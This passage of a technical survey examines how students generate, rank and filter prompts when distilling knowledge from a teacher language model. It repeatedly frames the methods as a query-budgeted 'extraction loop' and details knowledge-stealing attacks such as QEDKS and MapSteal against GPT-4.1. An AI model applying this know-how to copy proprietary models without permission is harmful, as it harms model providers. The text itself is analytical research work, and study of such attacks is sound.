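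With this rule and some simpler ones, the 175 seeds grew to 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed. Of the 200 examples reviewed after filtering, 184 had a valid instruction, 158 had a suitable input, 116 had a correct answer, and 108 were right in every respect. In an extraction loop, the teacher would replace the answers but not the unsuitable inputs, so at the same rate, at least 210 of every 1,000 queries would still use flawed prompts.

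Comparing prompts by meaning instead of wording can catch paraphrases. Magpie uses a separate model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. It then measures the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. Its filters require only that this distance be greater than zero, so they remove little beyond exact repeats. A higher threshold would remove more paraphrases, but also more questions that differ in a small but important detail.

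Checking whether a prompt is answerable is harder. Self-Instruct excludes instructions that contain words such as "image" or "graph", because a text model usually cannot carry out such instructions. Evol-Instruct uses ChatGPT to check whether a rewritten prompt adds anything to the original, and discards prompts that copy phrases from the rewriting instructions. It also discards a prompt if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, or if the answer consists only of punctuation and very common words. These last two checks can run only after the prompt has been answered, so in an extraction loop they would improve the training data without reducing the number of queries.

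Five of the eight measures Magpie uses for filtering need only the prompt: its length, subject, clarity, difficulty and distance from its neighbours. The other three depend on the answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model rated clarity and difficulty, so a student could perhaps rate them too. Qwen-2-7B rated the same prompts higher on both, so the ratings are not objective. Filtering helped overall. The best of six filter combinations for the 70-billion-parameter model's data produced a better student with 300,000 examples than the full million did without filtering, though no combination was best on every test.

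Removing duplicate prompts does not balance their subjects. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) handles this by having a model list topics first. A program removes repeated topics, and the model then writes instructions for the rest. Answers can be unbalanced too. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors, most were grammatical, so they had it choose the answer first and then write a sentence to match. Magpie can steer the subject by telling the model writing the prompts that it is, for example, an assistant for mathematics. Adding 150,000 prompts about mathematics, code and reasoning raised the student's score on GSM8K from 47.9% to 63.1%.

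### Learning by questioning a teacher

The methods above produce prompts in bulk, but a student can also read each reply before asking its next question. *INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman et al., 2024) studied this with 1,347 items: song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images. All dated from after the models' training, so the student could not already know them. The teacher could see the item, while the student could only ask about it. After each of five rounds, the student took the same nine-question quiz.

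On the text items, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 47.9% to 73.7% as a student, compared with 90.1% when it took the quiz as the teacher. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38.1% to 60.1%, and the 70B version from 60.3% to 76.8%. A written summary was still more efficient than the questions. GPT-4o mini scored 78.8% after reading one, and five rounds of questions then added only 2.4 points. The students kept the replies in their context and were never retrained, so the experiment shows that models can ask useful questions but does not test whether they would retain the knowledge after training.

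A further test comes close to comparing strong and weak questioners. Kendapadi and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model transcripts in which the 70-billion-parameter model had been both student and teacher. The smaller model scored almost three points higher with these than with its own conversations on film plots and song lyrics, less than one point higher on news, and almost three points lower on academic papers. The average score was about the same with either set of conversations, which seems to show that it matters little who asks, although the researchers conclude that reading someone else's conversation cannot replace asking one's own questions. They also tried to predict learning from 53 features of the conversations, such as vocabulary and relevance, and mostly failed.

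Training may help more than these features suggest. In the tutoring study described earlier, Ambati and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter students to question a fixed 72-billion-parameter teacher. One version of each student learned from its own best questions, and another learned from the best questions of a stronger 30-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, learning from their own questions raised the two students' success rates by an average of 7.0 and 10.1 points over the rounds, while learning from the stronger model's questions raised them by 8.5 and 10.9. Both versions matched the final result of a student without this training in three fewer turns. The stronger model's questions were slightly better examples, but using them required running another model.

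*Ask-E* (August 2026) removes the teacher. It trains a model with four billion parameters only to write mathematics questions of suitable difficulty. Difficulty is judged by 12 models that are no better at mathematics than the one being trained, and a bonus rewards variety. The trained model also became better at solving problems, although it was not given a stronger model's reasoning. Unclear questions tended to look too hard, which may be why the training worked better when it rewarded questions that were too easy more than those that were too hard. A loop that looks for prompts the student gets wrong could collect badly written questions for the same reason.

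None of these studies isolates the student's effect as the prompt writer in an extraction loop. Hui and colleagues come closest to isolating the writer's effect on prompt quality because they kept the answering model fixed, but their prompt writers were finished chat models that were not trained on its answers. Ambati and colleagues trained the student to ask questions, but not on the teacher's replies. A direct test would keep the seeds, teacher, filters and query budget the same and compare prompts written by the current student, a copy of it from before the first round, and a stronger model. Without such a test, nobody knows whether learning from the teacher makes a student better at writing the next prompts.

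## Who decides what to ask next: the student, a selection rule or the teacher

A loop usually has more candidate prompts than its query budget can cover. If the contract-law copier has 800 candidate questions and can request only 120 answers, it needs a way to rank the questions, whichever model wrote them. Researchers have ranked prompts by the student's mistakes, a judge's assessment of the student's answers, and the student's own uncertainty. Others leave the student out and have the teacher suggest the next topics.

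### Building on the student's mistakes

*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) used the simplest signal, whether the student gets a question right. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on a small seed set of questions with known answers, then tested it on the same questions. For each question the student still got wrong, they gave the question and its answer to the teacher, GPT-3.5, which wrote a new question-and-answer pair that tested the same idea in a different way. They added the new pairs to the training data, retrained the student from its original parameters, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

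On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, a student trained on 149 seeds alone scored 1.5%. The loop raised this to 25.7%, which ordinary training reached only with 1,494 real problems. Repeated testing contributed to the gain. With 100 seeds, the final student scored 16.3% when the teacher wrote all its new problems at once, five for each of the first student's errors. It scored 23.7% when the teacher spread almost the same number of problems over ten rounds, with the student tested again before each one. On CaseHOLD, the test about court decisions, the same change raised the score from 59.9% to 64.5%.

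The GSM8K score fell to 14.7% when Lee and colleagues kept training the previous round's student instead of retraining from the original parameters. They suspect that this student overfitted to the few seeds. Overfitting would also explain why the run produced only 230 new problems instead of 471, since a student that has memorised the seeds makes fewer errors on them.

The teacher wrote new problems only from the seeds, not from its own earlier problems. If the student gets at least a share p of the whole collection wrong each round, writing from all of it multiplies its size by at least 1 + p per round. Writing from n seeds adds at most n pairs per round. In a test where the teacher wrote from the whole collection, it produced 4,302 problems instead of 471, and the student's score fell to 18.3%. Lee and colleagues had found logical errors in some generated problems, and writing new problems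 from those could spread the errors.

An extraction loop has no answer key, but the copier can use the teacher's earlier answers as one and count each disagreement as a student error. This requires no new queries. It does not help rank new questions, because the copier would have to ask the teacher each one to find out whether the student was wrong.

### Asking a stronger model where the student is weak

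Marking answers right or wrong works for sums and multiple-choice questions but not for essays or advice. For open-ended prompts, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, used ChatGPT as a judge. It saw the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt and gave each a score. Because such judges can favour an answer for its position, it scored every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The gap for a prompt x is

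d(x) = score of T(x) − score of S(x),

with both scores averaged over the two readings. A prompt counted as hard if the gap was at least 1.

ChatGPT was also the teacher and the prompt writer. It modelled half of the new prompts on hard ones and half on easy ones, and was told to make the second half more unusual. Three rounds of 6,000 new prompts each expanded the 52,000 instructions from *Alpaca* to 70,000. The aim, as with the image generators, was to find disagreement between teacher and student, but a judge's opinion replaced the gradient.

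Jiang and colleagues tried other mixes with a seven-billion-parameter student. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the student scored 30.8% with only hard prompts, 24.3% with only easy ones and 32.0% with equal numbers of each. Using two hard prompts for each easy one raised the score to 33.1%, but the equal mix did better on the two other tests. The whole procedure took about 450,000 calls to ChatGPT, more than six for every training example.

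*Evolving Knowledge Distillation with Large Language Models and Active Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvoKD, a method that gives the teacher a larger role. The teacher, GPT-3.5, receives examples that the student classified correctly and examples that it got wrong, and describes the student's weakness. GPT-3.5 then writes equal numbers of hard and easy sentences to fit the description. It labels them in a separate conversation, because Liu and colleagues thought that a model asked for difficult examples might mislabel some on purpose. On two of their tasks, the average score fell from 84.7 to 77.4 when GPT-3.5 wrote and labelled the sentences in one conversation.

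The students were small BERT classifiers that sorted news stories or labeled reviews as positive or negative. With one real example per class, EvoKD averaged 81.9 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false positives. AugGPT, which rephrases the real examples regardless of how the student performs, averaged 69.4. EvoKD's lead shrank from 12.5 points with one example per class to 3.8 with three and 1.5 with five, so feedback on the student's weaknesses helped most when there was very little real data.

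Leaving out the easy sentences lowered EvoKD's average on the same two tasks from 84.7 to 62.3, a much larger drop than in *Lion*. Liu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which a student trained only on hard cases gets worse at the ones it could already handle. EvoKD and *Lion* both keep training the same student from round to round, mainly on new material. LLM2LLM generates new examples only from the student's errors and seems to do well without deliberately easy ones, but it restarts the student each round and trains it on everything collected so far. Easy prompts may therefore help by preventing forgetting, and a method that restarts the student may not need them.

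### Measuring uncertainty without an answer key

Active learning began with a similar problem, where a researcher has a large pool of unlabelled examples but a person can label only some of them. One common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples the model is least sure about. For a classifier, these are those whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes, so Kessler and colleagues use the loss. The student answers question x, choosing the most likely token at each step. If its answer ŷ has n tokens, the question's score is

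s(x) = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁),

where p is the student's own probability for each token. This is the usual training loss, with the student's answer in place of the teacher's. Suppose that the student answers two questions with three tokens each. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the first answer and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 for the second, the scores are 0.14 and 0.80, and the second question ranks higher.

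The score requires neither a correct answer nor a call to the teacher, so a copier can rank thousands of candidates on its own machine. But a question that the student answers confidently and wrongly gets a low score, so the rule skips it. Ranking questions by the student's loss on the correct answer would catch such cases, but it worked less well when Kessler and colleagues tried it on GSM8K. One possible reason is that reference answers differ from the student's in wording and layout, which raises the loss even on problems the student can solve.

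In ordinary active learning, the annotator labels the selected example. Here, the teacher writes a new question based on the selected one and answers only the new one, so the student's uncertainty affects the training data only indirectly.

### Comparing selection rules with random choice

Kessler and colleagues tested this rule and several others on four reasoning tasks, with a different student for each. Math1-3 contains the three easiest levels of a set of competition problems, and ProntoQA consists of artificial true-or-false logic problems. In Game of 24, the student must make 24 from four numbers. The student scores below are for selection by high loss.

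| Task | Seed questions | Student | New pairs | Student's final score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10,000 | 80.6% | 94.9% |
| Math1-3 | 3,504 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| ProntoQA | 2,880 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8,000 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Game of 24 | 2,217 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6,000 | 85.0% | 22.6% |

In each round, the teacher produced 1,000 new pairs from 1,000 selected seeds, and the student trained from scratch on everything collected so far. The pool of seeds never changed, so every new question was based directly on a real one. GPT-4o was the teacher for the first three tasks. For GSM8K, it was told to change the names, objects and quantities in a problem and add one to three operations, which was meant to make the new problems slightly harder. In Game of 24, the student could end up far better than its teacher,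 o3-mini, because o3-mini worked backwards from solved puzzles to new ones and a program checked the arithmetic.

The comparison included random choice, which ignores the student and so amounts to producing all the data in advance. Depending on the task, random choice needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best rule. Choosing questions on which the student's loss was high was the best rule overall, in that other rules beat it least often across all tasks and dataset sizes. Choosing questions with low loss did worse. Drawing questions at random with probabilities that rose with the loss also did worse, because the draws looked almost like an ordinary random sample.

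More elaborate rules did worse than high loss overall. One selected the questions on which a separate reward model, a network trained to rate answers, gave the student's answer a low rating. It did slightly better than high loss on ProntoQA but worse than random choice on Game of 24, where the reward model rated long answers more highly. The mix of hard and easy questions from *Lion*, and a rule called BADGE that combines uncertainty with variety, were hardly better than random choice overall.

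Choosing only the questions that a judge rated as hard worked fairly well but took a lot of computation, because the teacher has to answer each candidate question and compare its answer with the student's before it writes anything new. Kessler and colleagues counted the tokens that the teacher read and wrote on GSM8K, and the two judge-based rules used far more than the others. They concluded that this computation would be better used to generate more training pairs. The same reasoning applies to a copier, who would have to use part of the query budget on judging unless another model did it.

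A separate comparison tested two selection rules that need correct answers. Selecting questions that the student got wrong, as in LLM2LLM, worked about as well as selecting those with high loss on Math1-3 and Game of 24, and at least as well on ProntoQA, but it did much worse than random choice on GSM8K. A rule based on EvoKD, which took equal numbers of right and wrong answers, also did worse than random choice on GSM8K. These findings do not directly contradict Lee and colleagues' good results on GSM8K, which came from a much weaker student and showed the largest gains with far fewer seeds. But they show that errors are a less dependable signal than the 2024 results suggested.

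Selection can help only if the new questions share the property for which the original ones were selected. Kessler and colleagues checked this by comparing the student's loss on the selected questions with its loss on the teacher's rewritten versions. Across rounds and selection rules, the median loss of the selected questions predicted the median loss of the new ones very well. For individual questions, the correlation was low, though clearly above zero, so a hard question about damages may well lead to an easy one.

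### Student uncertainty in an extraction attack

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, used a similar signal for extraction. In their method, QEDKS, a program takes technical terms from the teacher's first answers and puts them into four templates for questions about what something is, what types it has, what it does and what larger thing it belongs to. The student answers all the waiting questions, and the one with the highest perplexity goes to the teacher. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it ranks questions in the same order as s(x). The two questions in the example above would have perplexities of 1.16 and 2.23.

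The student then trains on the answer before the program picks the next question. If the answer covers several topics, the program writes a follow-up question about each. The program also regularly groups recent answers by meaning and asks a question from the smallest group, which should keep the loop from staying too long on one subject.

The teacher was GPT-4.1, with a budget of 500 queries. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama student from 49.0% to 62.0%. An older method, Model Leeching, sent questions from public datasets without using any feedback and reached 58.1%. The researchers also removed parts of QEDKS one at a time:

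| Version | MedQA | FOMC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| Without student feedback | 58.9% | 53.9% |
| Without follow-up questions | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Without the check for neglected groups | 60.8% | 53.4% |

FOMC tests understanding of statements about US monetary policy. Feedback from the student added about three points in medicine and almost nothing in finance, although Li, Yuan and colleagues describe its effect as particularly strong on FOMC. Follow-up questions, whose subjects come from the teacher's answers, helped on both tests.

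The researchers also used EvoKD as a baseline, but replaced its generated prompts with fixed questions from public datasets to isolate the effect of question order. Kessler and colleagues used the name EvoKD for a simplified version that kept the balance of right and wrong answers but dropped the teacher's description of the student's weaknesses. Neither paper therefore tested the complete method.

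### Letting the teacher propose the next topic

*MapSteal*, published in October 2026, has the same first author as QEDKS but does not use the student during collection. Instead, Li and colleagues keep a map of things to ask about. Each entry has five fields: an object (such as acute appendicitis), a facet of it (such as its clinical features), a condition (such as old age), the exact information wanted, and the decision that the information should support.

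The copier starts from a few dozen hand-prepared questions, called roots. Along with each answer and explanation, the teacher proposes new entries. A proposed entry can change the object, facet or condition, or change only the information requested. A program rejects incomplete proposals and exact duplicates, and converts each accepted entry into a question when its turn comes. In one run, a question about appendicitis led to one about its features in elderly patients, and then to one about its features in elderly patients with cognitive impairment. Another branch went from treatment for patients allergic to penicillin to treatment for patients allergic to two kinds of antibiotic.

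In medicine, the program accepted about 2.6 proposals per call, so the waiting list grew much faster than the copier could work through it. The next question comes from the root r* that has the smallest values in

r* = argmin over r of (Eᵣ, τᵣ, id(r)),

where Eᵣ is the number of follow-up questions that the teacher has already answered for root r, and τᵣ is the queue position of that root's oldest waiting entry. The program compares τᵣ only if two roots have the same Eᵣ, and uses the root's identifier as a last resort. Suppose that roots on the formation, termination and breach of contracts have had two, two and four follow-ups. Breach has to wait, and the next question comes from whichever of the other two has the older entry. This divides the budget evenly among the roots without estimating what the student would learn from an answer.

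The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and gave each method a budget of 500 answers. For medicine, MapSteal's 500 consisted of 40 existing pairs, 35 roots and 425 follow-ups. The students were Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion parameters, and each took three medical and three cybersecurity tests. MapSteal had the highest mean accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of student and test, and QEDKS led in the other six. The results for the middle-sized student were:

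| Test | Untrained student | EvoKD | QEDKS | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 56.6% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| MedQA | 62.1% | 63.5% | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 16.7% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| CyberMetric | 83.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| SecEval | 80.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| CTI-Bench | 65.7% | 63.8% | 67.3% | 66.6% |

Most of MapSteal's leads over QEDKS were smaller than two points. QEDKS won on CTI-Bench, a test about cyber threats, with all three students. EvoKD was often worse than no training, and its three runs on MedMCQA with the smallest student scored 31.2%, 44.8% and 45.6%.

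These narrow margins are difficult to interpret because Li and colleagues collected only one set of answers for each MapSteal configuration. They trained three students on that set, so the variation they report comes from training alone. For QEDKS and EvoKD, they repeated the whole process three times. GPT-4.1 can reply differently to the same prompt, and a different early proposal would lead to a different map. A second MapSteal run might therefore have changed the winner in some of the closer cases.

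The methods also used very different amounts of text for the same number of answers. In medicine, MapSteal's calls cost $5.10, against $1.31 for QEDKS. MapSteal's prompts were longer because each one includes the current entry and earlier proposals, but its longer replies added slightly more to the cost difference. The teacher wrote about 318,000 tokens for MapSteal and 54,000 for QEDKS. The student never saw the proposals in MapSteal's output, but it did train on the explanations, so MapSteal's advantage may come partly from richer answers and not only from a better choice of topics. QEDKS, however, needs the student running and training throughout the collection, and each run took about two hours on a graphics processor.

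Further experiments with the middle-sized student suggest that the map's structure helps a little. The average over the three medical tests was 48.9% with the full map, 47.8% without changes of condition and 47.7% with a simplified map that recorded only objects and facets. The simplified map differed in other ways too, so its lower score does not show which fields matter. The full map scored higher even though 31% of its questions were near-duplicates, against 9% for the simplified map, so variety does not explain the difference. Starting from one root instead of 35 still gave an average of 48.0%.

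Most of the improvement came from the 40 existing pairs, not the map. Training on those pairs alone raised the student's average from 45.2% to 47.3%, and the other 460 answers added 1.6 points. In other subjects, Li and colleagues compared the full 500 answers with the answers to the roots alone. The follow-ups added 0.9 points in cybersecurity but lowered the score by 2.4 points in law, and scores were also slightly lower in computer science and business. The map for law kept growing normally, so a copier watching only the map could not have seen that the extra answers were making the student worse.

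### How far to trust a mistake

Li and colleagues left out the student, the four-billion-parameter model, because 129 of its 179 errors in the preliminary medical test disappeared when they reworded the questions. The 179 don't include another 16 errors that they judged ambiguous or unsuitable.

The test covered only questions the student had answered wrong, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. The student gets some multiple-choice questions right or wrong by chance, so it will usually do better on a second attempt at the ones it missed. Rewording the questions it had answered correctly would show how many of those answers become wrong. Li and colleagues state that the result does not prove student feedback ineffective.

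It also fits better with Kessler and colleagues' results than it first appears. They too found that individual questions are a noisy guide, since the difficulty of one question only weakly predicts the difficulty of the question the teacher derives from it. Their rule works on batches of 1,000, in which much of the noise averages out. QEDKS chooses one question at a time, so it depends more on each measurement, which may be one reason feedback helped it on one test but not the other.

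The two lines of work do not show whether student feedback helps in general. Kessler and colleagues compared student feedback with random choice on mathematics and logic, using thousands of seeds and up to 10,000 new pairs. Li and colleagues tested medical and security knowledge with 500 answers, and their baselines were complete methods that differed from MapSteal in much more than feedback. Both measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so neither shows which approach copies the teacher more closely. A more informative experiment would keep MapSteal's waiting list and vary only the rule for choosing from it, comparing the even rotation, random choice and the student's loss.

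Such a combination makes sense because the student's loss can rank only questions that already exist, while the teacher can propose new topics. If none of the contract-law questions mentions frustration, the rule that releases both sides when performance becomes impossible, measuring the student's uncertainty will not bring it up, but a teacher that proposes related topics can. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) compared ways of exploring a model's knowledge and found that repeatedly dividing a subject into smaller topics worked best. The student's loss can then help decide whether a topic the teacher has proposed is worth a query.

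## What grows and what degrades from round to round

Growth in one part of a loop doesn't reliably predict growth in the others, as MapSteal's run in law showed. It therefore helps to track four quantities separately: the number of prompts, their coverage, the student's skill and the quality of the data.

The copier controls the number of prompts. If every round adds 120, the collection grows linearly. If every answer leads to two more prompts and the copier sends them all, the number of new prompts doubles each round. Coverage grows more slowly than the number of prompts whenever new prompts repeat old ones. The student's skill can stall even while coverage rises, because the student may already know the new answers or may fail to retain them.

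Quality here means the share of training pairs that have a clear question and a correct, useful answer. It can fall as the questions get harder, but it can also rise without any new prompts. When Kessler and colleagues trained students on 1,000 seed questions, replacing the original answers with the teacher's raised the students' scores considerably. They think the teacher's answers had better formatting and clearer reasoning.

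### A simple model of coverage

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let c(t) be the coverage after t rounds, a the number of new areas that each covered area suggests per round, and R the largest share of the teacher's behaviour that the student's prompts can ever reach. Then

c(t+1) = c(t) + a·c(t)·(1 − c(t)/R).

The product a·c(t) represents the suggestions, and the bracket is the fraction of them that lead to new areas. At first the bracket is close to 1, so coverage multiplies by about 1 + a each round. As coverage approaches R, most suggestions lead back to areas the loop has already covered. The table starts at 1% coverage.

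| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, R = 100% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| a = 1, R = 60% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 53% | 59% |
| a = 0.5, R = 100% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 15% | 22% |

The first two rows are almost the same up to round 4, so you can tell very little about the ceiling from rapid early growth. Coverage grows fastest when it is near half of R, then slows. Over eight rounds, halving a reduces coverage far more than lowering R to 60% does, and a falls whenever the student rewords old questions instead of finding new subjects.

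The model also applies only if the copier can send every suggestion. If the teacher's behaviour consists of 10,000 areas and each prompt touches one, the first row needs 100 seeds, then 100, 199 and 394 prompts in the next three rounds. A budget of 500 queries would run out in the third round, with coverage at about 5%. If the copier sends a fixed number of prompts per round, as Kessler and colleagues did, coverage grows linearly at best, however quickly the list of candidates grows.

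### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text has a bad reputation, largely because of *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a study of chains of models in which each trains on the previous one's output. In early model collapse, the models lose the rare cases, or tails, of the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little.

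Sampling alone can make rare subjects disappear. Suppose that one contract-law question in 500 concerns guarantees, and that each model learns from 500 questions written by the previous one. The chance that a sample contains no question about guarantees is (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%. A model that learned such a sample perfectly would never write about guarantees, and neither would the models after it. Repeating this process long enough leaves a single kind of question. Real models add errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

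Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. Training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, which trained only on text from their predecessors, did worse on the real text, although they still learned part of the task. The generated text became more typical overall, but it also included passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth model wrote about translation into more than 100 languages. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

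An extraction loop differs in where the answers come from. Let qₜ(x) be the probability that round t produces the prompt x. A model that trains on its own output learns from pairs with probability

qₜ(x) · Sₜ(y | x),

where the second factor is the student's own probability of answering y. In an extraction loop, the pairs have probability

qₜ(x) · T(y | x).

The teacher stays the same from round to round, so only the choice of prompts can drift. If the student stops generating prompts about guarantees, it stops learning about them, but the teacher can still answer such prompts, so a single new one would bring the subject back into the training data.

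### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each fitted model labels the next batch of data, with some random noise added. The expected error after n rounds is

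σ²d / (m − d − 1) × k(n),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and m the number of examples per round. The multiplier k(n) depends on what happens to the old data.

| Data for round n | k(n) | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's labels, m examples | n | 10 |
| Only the latest model's labels, n·m examples | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.93 |
| Original data and every model's labels | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 |
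| A fixed teacher's labels in every round, all kept | 1/n | 0.10 |

The third sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so keeping the data bounds the error. The last row follows from the same algebra, although it is not a result from the paper. It assumes that the original relationship labels every batch with fresh noise, so the error shrinks as the noise averages out. However, this error measures distance from the teacher, and averaging does not correct the teacher's consistent mistakes.

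Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small language models on short children's stories. For a GPT-2 model with nine million parameters, the loss on held-out stories was 1.82 in the first round. By the fourth round it had fallen to 1.74 when all the data was kept, but had risen to 2.39 when the data was replaced. It still rose to 2.18 when the synthetic replacement set was as large as the accumulated collection. The accumulating models also took more training steps, which may explain part of their improvement. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment somewhat resembles extraction in which the copier keeps the teacher's text and adds the student's own.

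Keeping the data gave weaker protection for images. In a test on photographs of faces, it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses appeared less often in the generated faces.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) presents the same limit in a more general setting, and *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the regression result to inputs that change between rounds, as prompts do in an extraction loop. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation protects only sufficiently well-behaved models, and that some others collapse severely despite it. Even a limited error can be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a large amount of accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

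Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it supported their view because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 accumulation paper, argue that discarding all old data is unrealistic but that losing rare cases is a real danger. An extraction loop that keeps its old pairs is partly protected against forgetting rare subjects, but only those it has already covered.

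### A loop without a teacher

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop with no teacher at all, which makes it a useful comparison. They start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

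1 − 2·|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match. From 8,000 problems per round, a filter keeps those with between three and seven matching answers. The Solver then trains on these, with a reward for each answer that matches the label.

The table tracks a Solver with four billion parameters. The score is its average on seven mathematics tests, and the last two columns give the share of labels that each of two judges marked correct.

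| Round | Score | Correct labels, GPT-4o | Correct labels, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.57 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not reported | 42.2% |

The judges disagree by as much as 14 points, but both found that data quality declined steadily. The problems were getting harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The Solver's score rose for three rounds while data quality fell, and then the score fell too.

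Wrong labels seem to explain only part of the decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, whereas the larger model kept improving until fewer than 50% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributes. Removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76.

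A single model that both wrote and solved the problems peaked at a score of 47.31 after one round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Its labels were less accurate than those of the two-model version in every round. A student in an extraction loop may also write its own questions, but the teacher supplies the answers. Those answers can still become less accurate if the questions become hard for the teacher too. But training the student on wrong answers does not make the teacher's next answers worse, whereas the Solver trains on its own answers, so its mistakes can make its later answers worse.

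### How prompts narrow

Prompts can become repetitive even when the teacher is fixed and no model is being trained. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions on introductory biology and computer science, cleared the conversation and repeated the request 200 times. They used embeddings to compare the questions by meaning and found that 34% of those in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 4% when they asked for ideas about sustainable packaging, so how much the prompts repeat depends a lot on the subject.

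Their remedy discards obvious ideas, rejects near-duplicates of earlier ones, and tells the model which subjects it has neglected. It reduced measured repetition to zero. That result is weaker evidence because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold, although a check with a different embedding model gave similar results. The number of distinct groups of ideas is better evidence. It was 17 or 18 in every run with the remedy and ranged from 2 to 17 without it. Removing duplicates alone was not enough, because the model also needs some indication of what to try next.

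*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an extraction loop. In each round the student writes many candidate instructions, a selection rule picks some, and a strong outside model labels them. A fresh copy of the same base model then trains on everything collected so far. The data accumulate and the answers do not depend on the student alone, so the usual causes of collapse should be weak.

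Luo and colleagues still found a problem they call polarisation. After an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic data, its estimated skill on GSM8K problems about money and data improved, while its weaker skills in algebra and scheduling got worse. They inferred these skills from patterns of right and wrong answers, using a method from educational testing. They attribute the polarisation to an unguided student writing mostly about what it already does well. It can be missed in an average score because the gains offset the losses.

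KITE, a method from Luo and colleagues, has the student write instructions about its weakest skills and makes the wording less predictable. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by r^α, where r is the token's rank from most to least likely and α sets the strength of the change. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α is 1, the products are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling. Luo and colleagues report that simply raising the randomness of sampling varied the wording but did not reliably produce more useful instructions.

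These are the students' averages over four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning:

| Student | Before training | Human data | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |

Plain Self-Instruct raised the averages by only about half a point, while KITE raised them by about two. Narrow prompts may therefore waste much of a query budget without visibly lowering the overall score.

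### Copied errors and badly posed questions

The mistakes a student inherits from its teacher limit its accuracy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a similar limit for models that train on their own output after a fixed outside verifier has filtered it. Such a model improves at first and then converges to the verifier's knowledge, and a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. In an extraction loop the teacher writes the answers, so it probably influences the student more than a verifier would.

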